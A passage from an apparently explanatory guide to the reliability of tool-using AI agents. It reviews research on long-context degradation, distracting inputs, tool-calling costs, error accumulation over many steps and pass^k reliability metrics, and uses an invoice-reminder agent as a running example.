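The third pattern also appears in the totals. Once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, most models' tool calls stopped increasing, even though the amount to read kept growing. Models that retrieved more text tended to score higher, so an agent that keeps its prompt short by reading less may do worse. A builder can catch this failure by comparing the number of records an agent fetched with the total the tool reports.

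LOCA-bench does not isolate length, however. A larger environment also contains more records to fetch, compare and write down, and an agent could make more mistakes for that reason alone. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) looked at prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Performance fell as the number of items rose, but padding each item from about 136 tokens to 326 changed the results very little, which suggests that the number of items mattered more than the length. Those items were short, so the result may not hold for prompts of 100,000 tokens. Researchers could test an agent the same way, by keeping the number of invoices at 20, adding irrelevant fields to each one, and checking whether accuracy still falls.

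Truncation also complicates the scores, because the harness cut off the oldest text when a run exceeded the model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so its score of 14.7% partly reflects missing text. The same probably applies at the 128K size, where its runs averaged 433,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 had a larger window of 400,000 tokens, so its fall from 72.0% to 21.3% is better evidence of trouble with text the model could still see. Zeng and colleagues also found that scores rose at the same environment size when code processed tool results outside the prompt. This too suggests that text in the prompt causes some of the harm, though code may just be better at working through every page.

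The opposite result needs similar care. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents hold up remarkably well on projects ranging from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. In the default setup, the agent starts with little more than an introductory file and a list of file names, and the harness begins compressing files when the window is 40% full, so the project can become 100 times larger without the prompt growing much. A plot of accuracy against project size may therefore be weak evidence about context rot, and the horizontal axis should instead show the prompt length recorded at each call.

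### Results from later models

Finding text in a long prompt has become much less of a problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, eight similar requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. Willison reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million.

Scores on LOCA-bench have also risen sharply. In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) list a score of 49.3% for MiniMax M3 in a ReAct loop at the 256K size, more than twice GPT-5.2's score. They also ran Qwen3.8-Max in a harness that periodically summarizes the history. Even with the summaries, the share of tasks it completed fell from 86.7% to 65.3% when the environment doubled from 128K to 256K.

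## Testing whether irrelevant text misleads the agent

A test of distraction changes what the extra text is about while keeping the length fixed, unlike a test of length, which changes how much text the model reads.

In 2023, researchers built the GSM-IC test set by adding irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems, and the performance of the models of the time fell sharply. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. Grade-school maths has since become easy for the leading models, so newer tests use longer or more deceptive text.

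### Kinds of distracting text

How much a text distracts a model depends on how it relates to the task. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of text and illustrate them with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They put a short text before the sentence and measured the change in the logit for "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The last column gives an equivalent of each kind for the invoice agent.

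| Kind of text | Example | Change in logit | Equivalent in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | The record for customer C-88 |
| Contradicts the answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | An outdated record for C-88 with an old email address |
| Same kind of fact, different subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | Another customer's record |
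| Unrelated statement | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | A news article |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 | A stray word |

A fall of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth if the scores of all other words stay the same. The remark about computers lowered support for the right answer almost as much as the false statement did, although the false statement also offers a rival answer. The sentence about France helped because it gives an example of how to complete the question. An agent can't count on that benefit, because it often has to copy a value from the prompt, and another customer's record contains a wrong value in the right format.

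Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy loss inside five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models' stored information about the subject of the question stayed intact when unrelated text came first. But a few attention heads, the units that carry information from one position in the text to another, shifted part of their attention to the added text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks. These results suggest how irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it contains no competing answer, but the models are small and old, and the fix requires access to their internals.

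### Adding distractors to a known task

Tests of agents mostly use random text, unrelated chat history and hard negatives, which are texts that resemble what the task needs but don't supply it. Tools that the task doesn't need can also distract a model. To test the invoice agent, a builder can run four versions of a task that the agent completes reliably.

| Version | Added text | Place in the prompt |
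|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | |
| Random text | An encyclopedia article | In the result of `find_invoices` |
| Unrelated chat | A conversation with the same user about booking a hotel | Before the request |
| Hard negative | A paid invoice from a customer with nearly the same name, padded with random text | In the result of `find_invoices` |

The three additions should have the same number of tokens, which is why the hard negative needs padding.

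The position of a distractor also matters. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) puts every distractor before the question, because when a long chat follows the question, a model tends to answer the last chat message instead. In a tool-use loop, however, tool results arrive after the request, so a builder should put each distractor where it would appear in practice, even if that makes the task harder.

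A distractor must not change the right answer or give it away. Lee and colleagues had a model check each generated hard negative for both faults and discarded 2.7% of their examples. In the invoice task, the second invoice must be clearly marked as paid, or the agent could reasonably send two reminders.

Giving each decoy a unique email address helps identify the cause of an error. If a reminder goes to a decoy's address, that decoy almost certainly caused the error. An address that appears nowhere in the prompt suggests another cause. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* used this kind of check on GPT-4o. The model's accuracy fell as the number of decoy values in a passage grew, and every wrong answer was one of the decoys. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test had only ten trials per condition.

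The results for each kind of distractor should stay separate, because a pooled score could hide a serious weakness to hard negatives if random text did no harm. *MUDDLE* (2026), a document question-answering test, distinguishes documents on the same topic from random ones, and cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even improved the answers. A builder needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%.

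### NoisyBench

NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, provides the broadest set of results. It adds distractors to eleven existing tests of document question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, with 2,766 questions in each setting. The random documents come from a collection of Wikipedia-style passages, and the chats from a public archive of real conversations. For document questions, Lee and colleagues used the hard negatives already in the original tests. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text that echoed the question without helping to answer it.

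The two tool-use tests are the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, in which an agent uses a company's tools to serve a simulated customer. The table gives scores for two of the seven models.

| Model and score | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, average | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
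| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, average | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 49.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

These falls are large, but some look larger because Lee and colleagues averaged the scores with harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. With hard negatives, the ordinary mean of Gemini 2.5 Pro's eleven scores falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29% instead of the reported 38%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model whose retail score fell to 0.8 and whose ordinary mean falls by 45%.

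The tool-use scores are also stricter. A task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts, while most of the other tests require a single success. An agent with a 93% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row 75% of the time. At 80% per attempt, that share would fall to 41%, so a moderate loss of reliability can nearly halve the score.

Some of the points lost in the tool-use tests may also reflect a confused simulated customer and not a distracted agent. In the airline example that Lee and colleagues print, the hard negative is a rambling paragraph about loyalty schemes and promotional emails, placed just before the simulated customer's instructions. If only the customer read it, the agent was never exposed to the distraction. A builder can avoid this problem by changing only what the agent sees.

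Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, and the chats were the longest, so length may partly explain the gap between chats and documents. But length doesn't explain everything, because when Lee and colleagues combined two or three kinds of distractor and shortened each to keep the total length constant, the combinations did more damage than any single kind.

Distractors can also lead a model to fill in missing information. One question describes a lawyer and a bartender talking about their careers and asks who did well in high school. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model answered correctly when the prompt had no distractors. When random documents came before the question, the model followed a stereotype and chose the lawyer. On this test of social bias, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5, while random documents cut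 it only to 90.0. A test for the invoice agent could include a customer with no email address on file, next to a decoy who has one.

### Tools and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues also gave their models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools improved performance on clean inputs, but the models did worse with tools than without them when the inputs contained any of the three kinds of distractor.

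They suggest that an agent tends to treat whatever a tool returns as reliable evidence. They also blame early errors that carry over into later steps and needless retriever calls that add more irrelevant text. No experiment in the paper separates the three explanations.

Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. With hard negatives, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every test. Without distractors, the pattern depended on the test, and longer attempts did better on τ-bench's retail tasks. Models also reasoned for longer when the distractor was more similar to the question, but not when the distractor itself was longer.

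In one example of this, the model was asked for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It correctly identified the state as Texas, but then got sidetracked by documents about Tennessee, New York and the Great Lakes. It found the right answer, Fort Davis, but its own reasoning led it to reject that answer and choose Austin.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions. It doesn't show that long reasoning causes the errors, since a model that is failing to solve the question may write more before it stops. Cutting the reasoning short might therefore not reduce errors.

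These results seem to conflict with Rodionov and colleagues' finding that models reasoned less after a long passage of Shakespeare. The kind of text may explain the difference. A model can pass over Shakespeare quickly, but it has to inspect a hard negative to find out whether it matters. In an agent's log, a sudden jump in reasoning after a tool result may indicate that the result contains hard negatives.

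### The tool-use tax

An agent may do worse with tools because of the tool calling itself rather than the distractors. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) called this loss the "tool-use tax" in *Are Tools All We Need?* and tried to measure its parts. They added distracting sentences to GSM8K maths problems. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The added sentences included general remarks about selling clips, rewordings of the facts, rumours about Natalia's sales, and statements about other people selling clips.

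Zhang and colleagues then ran each model under four conditions, each adding one component to the one before. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy in per cent. The last column combines the clean problems with all four distracting versions.

| Condition | Clean problems | Problems with distractors | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without tools | 94.0 | 90.8 | 91.40 |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, but no tools | 80.0 | 78.2 | 78.56 |
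| Tool calls that return a useless placeholder | 53.4 | 50.3 | 50.92 |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 77.6 | 75.3 | 75.76 |

The difference between neighbouring rows gives the effect of each component:

- format: 78.56 − 91.40 = −12.84 points
- calling procedure: 50.92 − 78.56 = −27.64 points
- working calculator: 75.76 − 50.92 = +24.84 points

Together they give the full gap between the agent and plain reasoning:

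24.84 − 27.64 − 12.84 = −15.64 points.

The calculator does help, but by less than the format and the calling procedure cost.

Most of the gap exists without distractors, although the paper presents it as a result about them. On the clean problems, the agent scored 77.6% and plain reasoning scored 94.0%, a difference of 16.4 points. Adding distractors lowered the score by about 3 points without tools and about 2 with them, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of the calling procedure. The distractors were also mild, since Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote them to leave out numbers except when rewording facts from the problem.

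Even as a measure of the calling procedure, the figures depend on the prompt, which told the agent to use the calculator for all arithmetic and never to calculate in its head. An agent that obeys cannot do the arithmetic when the calculator returns a placeholder, so the loss of 27.64 points includes the effect of a broken tool, and the working calculator then recovers most of that loss. The prompt for plain reasoning also asked for the working before the answer, while the agent's final reply put the answer before its explanation. Part of the 15.64 points may come from this difference in order.

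In 70% of its wrong answers, the agent stopped before completing the calculation, which was the most common failure. The model rarely needed the calculator, since plain reasoning also solved 94% of the 669 problems that the agent solved with the working calculator but not with the placeholder. On HotpotQA, where the tools searched and read the supplied text, the whole gap was only 1.12 points. The tool-use procedure seems to reduce accuracy a lot when a tool repeats what the model can already do in one pass, and only slightly when there is little calculation to interrupt.

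Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier that could send the agent back for another tool call when it tried to finish. On held-out maths problems, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 73.28% to 77.04%, still well short of the 91.20% for plain reasoning. The study's other two models were Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini, so all its evidence comes from small or older models.

The two papers disagree about whether tools make distraction worse. Lee and colleagues found that tools helped until distractors appeared, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that tools hurt by about the same amount with or without distractors. The difference may lie in the tools, since a calculator returns only a number but a retriever can return more misleading text. A builder can find out which result applies to a particular agent by running the same tasks with and without tools, each with and without distractors.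 If distractors lower the agent's score more when it has tools, the tools are amplifying the distraction. If the drop is the same, the problem lies in the calling procedure or the prompt.

### Results from newer models

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, some newer than those in NoisyBench. It changed what the simulated customer wanted or how clearly it spoke ("user noise"), or changed the tool results ("tool noise"), while keeping every task solvable. The table shows the share of tasks completed on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with reasoning switched on.

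| Model | Original | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |

The model that scored highest on the original tasks had the largest drop in score under tool noise, so a high score on a clean test is weak evidence that an agent copes well with bad tool results.

The tool noise tests more than distraction, because it includes failed calls, truncated results and false data as well as redundant and misleading text. Wang and colleagues also tuned it to reduce o3's performance as much as possible. That probably makes it harsher than what most agents encounter, so the figures are better read as stress-test results than as a forecast of ordinary performance.

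Wang and colleagues ran several models with reasoning on and off. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, none of them scored lower with reasoning on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% with it and 48% without. Reasoning can therefore help overall even if the longest attempts at a given question are the least accurate.

Irrelevant text can also mislead larger models. Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that resistance to distractors improved with size, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well. The newest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.2, is several versions old, so a builder who uses a current model has to measure its resistance directly.

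### Training models to resist distraction

Lee and colleagues tried several fixes on three open models. Neither changing the prompt nor automatically rewriting or reorganizing the context made much difference. Fine-tuning on worked examples usually made the models worse.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good attempts, worked better. One version rewarded only correct answers. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful evidence into a marked passage. A second model compared that passage with the known evidence. Lee and colleagues call this added reward the Rationale-Aware Reward. The table shows average scores across the eleven tests.

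| Model and distractor | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper reports 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores it lists is 44.7. Even with the lower figure, this setting shows the largest gain from rewarding evidence. With hard negatives, the evidence reward added only about 2 points. It didn't help with τ-bench's retail tasks, where Qwen3-4B rose from 13.0 to 23.1 with the answer reward alone and to 22.4 with both rewards. The larger model started at 21.9 and ended at 21.3.

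In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on noisy inputs. The model attempted each task many times, at first with clean inputs only. Once its success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without, they made the noise harder and more frequent, up to half of all attempts. They judged whether a noisy attempt was better than average by comparing it only with other noisy attempts, so that the model wasn't penalized for getting a harder version of the task.

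Training with noise raised Qwen3-32B's score on noisy retail tasks from 31.14% to 43.20%. The same kind of training without noise raised it to 37.72%, so the noise accounts for about 5.5 of the 12 points gained. Training with noise also led to higher scores than training without it in the other five areas tested, and Chen and colleagues report gains on clean tests too. However, they measured resistance to noise on AgentNoiseBench, which several of them had helped to build, and its categories of noise largely match the ones used in training. The trained models had 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the results don't show whether they would resist kinds of distractors they weren't trained on.

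## Measuring how errors build up over many steps

Long prompts and distracting text make a single step more likely to go wrong. The harm to a whole run depends on how many steps it has and what the agent does after a mistake.

### The independent-step formula

A step is any piece of work that a grader can mark right or wrong, such as one tool call with its arguments. Step accuracy, *p*, is the share of steps done correctly. If every step has the same accuracy, steps don't affect each other, and the agent never repairs an error, the chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ.

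Horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Horizon at a 50% chance of success | Horizon at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

When per-step accuracy *p* is high, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

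Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the agent or its harness fixes a share *r* of all errors before they do any damage, the effective step accuracy is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, the effective success rate per step is 0.999, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. A check that catches and fixes nine in ten errors therefore extends the horizon as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many, provided the check doesn't introduce errors into correct steps.

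Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a version of this argument well known in March 2023 with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He applied it to tokens, arguing that each new token carries some risk of leading the answer off course. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to steps and draw a more hopeful conclusion, that small gains in step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. They also state the formula's two assumptions, both of which fail in real agents: step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the model never corrects itself.

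### Repairs and runs of errors

Agents correct some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. An unrepaired error therefore doesn't always make the task fail. The benefit of repair may be smaller than these figures suggest, because errors in easy tasks are probably easier to fix.

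Agents repair their mistakes much less often when no error message prompts them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in about one run in seven. If agents repaired one error in seven, a step accuracy of 99% would give a horizon of 81 steps instead of 69. The true share of errors repaired may be higher, because the study classified mistakes in failed runs, which are likely to contain few successful repairs.

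The speed of repair also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irrecoverable. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming irrecoverable. Without repair, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten survive, because five out of six errors are repaired before the run becomes irrecoverable. With a 5% chance of repair, only half of errors would be repaired in time. These numbers are invented, but a builder could replace them with estimates from an agent's logs.

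Steps also depend on each other. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied this in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Lee counted a call as off-path if half or fewer of the successful runs on that task had used the same tool. On tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, an off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

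This is strong evidence that off-path calls are not independent of each other, but it doesn't show why. An off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake, and a difficult part of a task could produce several in a row without one leading to the next. Researchers have to insert errors deliberately to find out whether they cause further errors.

### A running sum with planted errors

To measure how errors build up over many steps, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and reports the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, for example, the total after both is 57.

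The study scored a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn count as an error, so a fall in the score has to come from new mistakes.

The first experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With constant accuracy, that chance would fall to 50% at turn 15 if the model got about 95.5% of steps right. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up values or add two numbers. The difficulty came from also keeping track of the total.

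Either the longer prompt or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with others in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the longer prompt. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors.

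Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers increased. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, and larger models do this better, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely.

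The Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned when thinking was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right answer rather than produce the most likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn as new. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned.

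With thinking, models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. The table shows the highest counts for thinking models in September 2025, with the constant step accuracy that would produce each one.

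| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

All four models now have successors, so the records provide little evidence about current models. They do show how much a tiny difference in step accuracy can matter, since GPT-5's lead of 0.04 percentage points over Claude Sonnet 4 corresponds to a horizon five times as long.

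The evidence for self-conditioning in realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a text-based household game. But some of these agents may have repeated themselves only because they couldn't solve the next step.

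A builder can run a similar test on the invoice agent. The history contains 20 reminders, of which 0, 5, 10 or 20 state the wrong amount, and the model then writes a reminder for a new, unrelated invoice. The new reminder uses no data from the earlier ones, so if the agent makes more mistakes as the number of bad reminders rises, it is following their example.

### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

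Thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in its history. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 maths competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
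|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost only a few points, but Qwen3-32B, from the family that had resisted wrong sums, lost 23.5. Telling the open models in the prompt that the draft was wrong didn't restore their performance on most tasks. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the expressions the models wrote after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it.

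The difference probably comes from what the history contains. In the running sum, the errors are bare numbers from earlier turns, which a thinking model can ignore. A draft is a complete attempt at the current problem, and the model has to read it closely to check it. An agent that moves on to the next invoice after a mistake resembles the running-sum case, while one that retries a failed step with its previous attempt still in view is closer to the test with drafts.

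### MD5 in 196 tool calls

The evidence so far suggests that an agent might do better if it saw less of its own past work, but an experiment from September 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 starts with four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 rounds.

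Small tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order, copy the right numbers into each call, and rearrange the four numbers after every round. Computing one fingerprint takes 196 calls: two to set up, three per round and two to finish. Because each call depends on earlier ones, a single miscopied number makes the fingerprint wrong.

A step accuracy of 99% would give a 14% chance of success over 196 calls. On servers run by the provider Fireworks, 34 sessions produced a fingerprint and 21 of those (62%) were correct, which is equivalent to a step accuracy of 99.75%. Another 71 sessions produced no fingerprint because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted a development run. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the equivalent step accuracy is 99.2%. On another provider's servers, Groq's, only two of 73 sessions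 produced a fingerprint, and both were wrong. The experiment shows that the model can track exact numbers through a long chain of calls, but not that it does so reliably.

The errors weren't spread evenly over the run. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47. This would be extremely unlikely if the error rate were constant and errors were independent. A builder who plots errors by step number may find a similar cluster of errors, which would be easier to fix than a general lack of accuracy.

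Success depended on whether the harness sent the model's reasoning back to it with each call. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Copying the reasoning word for word into the model's visible messages didn't help. Pai and Xian describe these failures but give no success rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why one model needs its old reasoning and another doesn't

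The Qwen3 thinking models did well on the running sum without their earlier reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b needed its earlier reasoning to compute MD5. This could be because the running-sum prompt keeps the dictionary and all the earlier words, and each new message gives the next instruction, so a thinking model can add up the whole list again. In the MD5 task, no message states which round the model has reached or where each number belongs. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to work this out from a long series of nearly identical tool calls.

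Training may also be part of the explanation. The Qwen3 thinking models had learned to reason even when earlier reasoning was missing from the prompt. Missing information can't fully explain the failure of gpt-oss-120b, since the model also failed when the same text appeared elsewhere in the prompt. It may have learned to use its notes only when they are in the part of the prompt reserved for reasoning. Sinha and colleagues saw a related problem in Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step. When they removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether.

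The two results are therefore compatible. Wrong answers in the history can lead a model into more errors, while good working notes can keep it on track, and a harness that deletes old reasoning may remove both. However, Pai and Xian didn't plant errors in the history, and Sinha and colleagues didn't test the Qwen3 thinking models with their old reasoning left in.

A builder can test how keeping the reasoning affects a particular agent by running the same long task with and without it, then comparing the number of calls before the first error. The test should use the provider that will serve the finished agent. Pai and Xian found that some providers accept reasoning sent back to them and others reject it, so the same model can behave differently across providers.

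### Distortion that grows in a straight line

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (February 2026), Fan, Tan and colleagues mathematically analyzed agents that call tools through MCP and concluded that errors accumulate only linearly. This result seems to contradict the idea that success falls geometrically with the number of steps.

One method gives each response a distortion score from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of facts that are missing or wrong with a measure of how far the response's meaning is from that of the expected facts. The total distortion after *T* steps, *D*(*T*), is the sum of the scores.

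The proof follows the best possible forecast of the final total as the run proceeds. A sequence of such forecasts is a martingale, which means that the next forecast is on average equal to the current one. Fan and colleagues assume that a response's influence on later responses shrinks by a factor *β* at every step, starting from a strength *α* of at most 1. In a simple chain of calls, a single response can then move the forecast by no more than 1 + *α*/(1 − *β*). Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales, converts this limit on each movement into a limit on the whole run. With probability at least 1 − *η*, the total exceeds its expected value by less than

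(1 + *α*/(1 − *β*)) × √(2*T* ln(1/*η*)).

The expected total distortion grows at most linearly with *T*, and this margin grows with the square root of *T*, which rules out exponential growth.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The linear limit follows from the scoring alone, because *T* scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than *T*. The margin is also very wide. With *β* = 0.7, *α* = 1 and 95% confidence, it is 34 for a ten-step run, whose total can't exceed 10. It is smaller than the largest possible total only in runs longer than about 113 steps. For their graphs, Fan and colleagues used a narrower margin based on an estimate of how strongly the steps depend on each other.

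In the experiments, total distortion grew steadily by about 0.5 per step, reaching 5.26 after ten steps for Qwen2-7B. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tools returned stored answers. The researchers also controlled how often a query built on the previous response, so the experiments can't show whether the influence of errors fades in ordinary agents. Self-conditioning is a reason to doubt that it always fades.

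Fan and colleagues advise checking the agent's facts against an authoritative source about every nine steps. This is the number of steps an error's influence takes to fall below 5% when *β* = 0.7, not an experimental result. If *β* were 0.9, the same rule would give an interval of 29 steps. The rule therefore makes checks less frequent when errors persist longer, though a builder would want them to be more frequent.

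An agent's distortion can grow linearly while its chance of success falls geometrically. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors after *t* steps is 0.01*t*, and the chance of having no errors is 0.99ᵗ.

| Steps | Expected number of errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |

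The right measure depends on the task. A background report with two wrong details out of 200 may still be useful, so the agent's builder can track the average number of errors. If an agent calculates a payment through 200 steps that depend on one another, a single error can make the payment wrong, so the chance of an error-free run matters more than the average.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Step accuracy is often hard to measure because many tasks have more than one correct path. A builder can instead run the whole task several times and grade the final results. The usual score, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single run. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks, and it falls as *k* grows. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which rises with *k*.

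According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the metric comes from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. To estimate it, a builder runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. *MANTRA* (2026) gives the formula for one task as the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

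If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, the estimated chance that three runs all succeed (*k* = 3) is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method slightly overestimates the chance on average.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every task 20 times, and a script checked the final state of the databases. The table gives results for three of the models.

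| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
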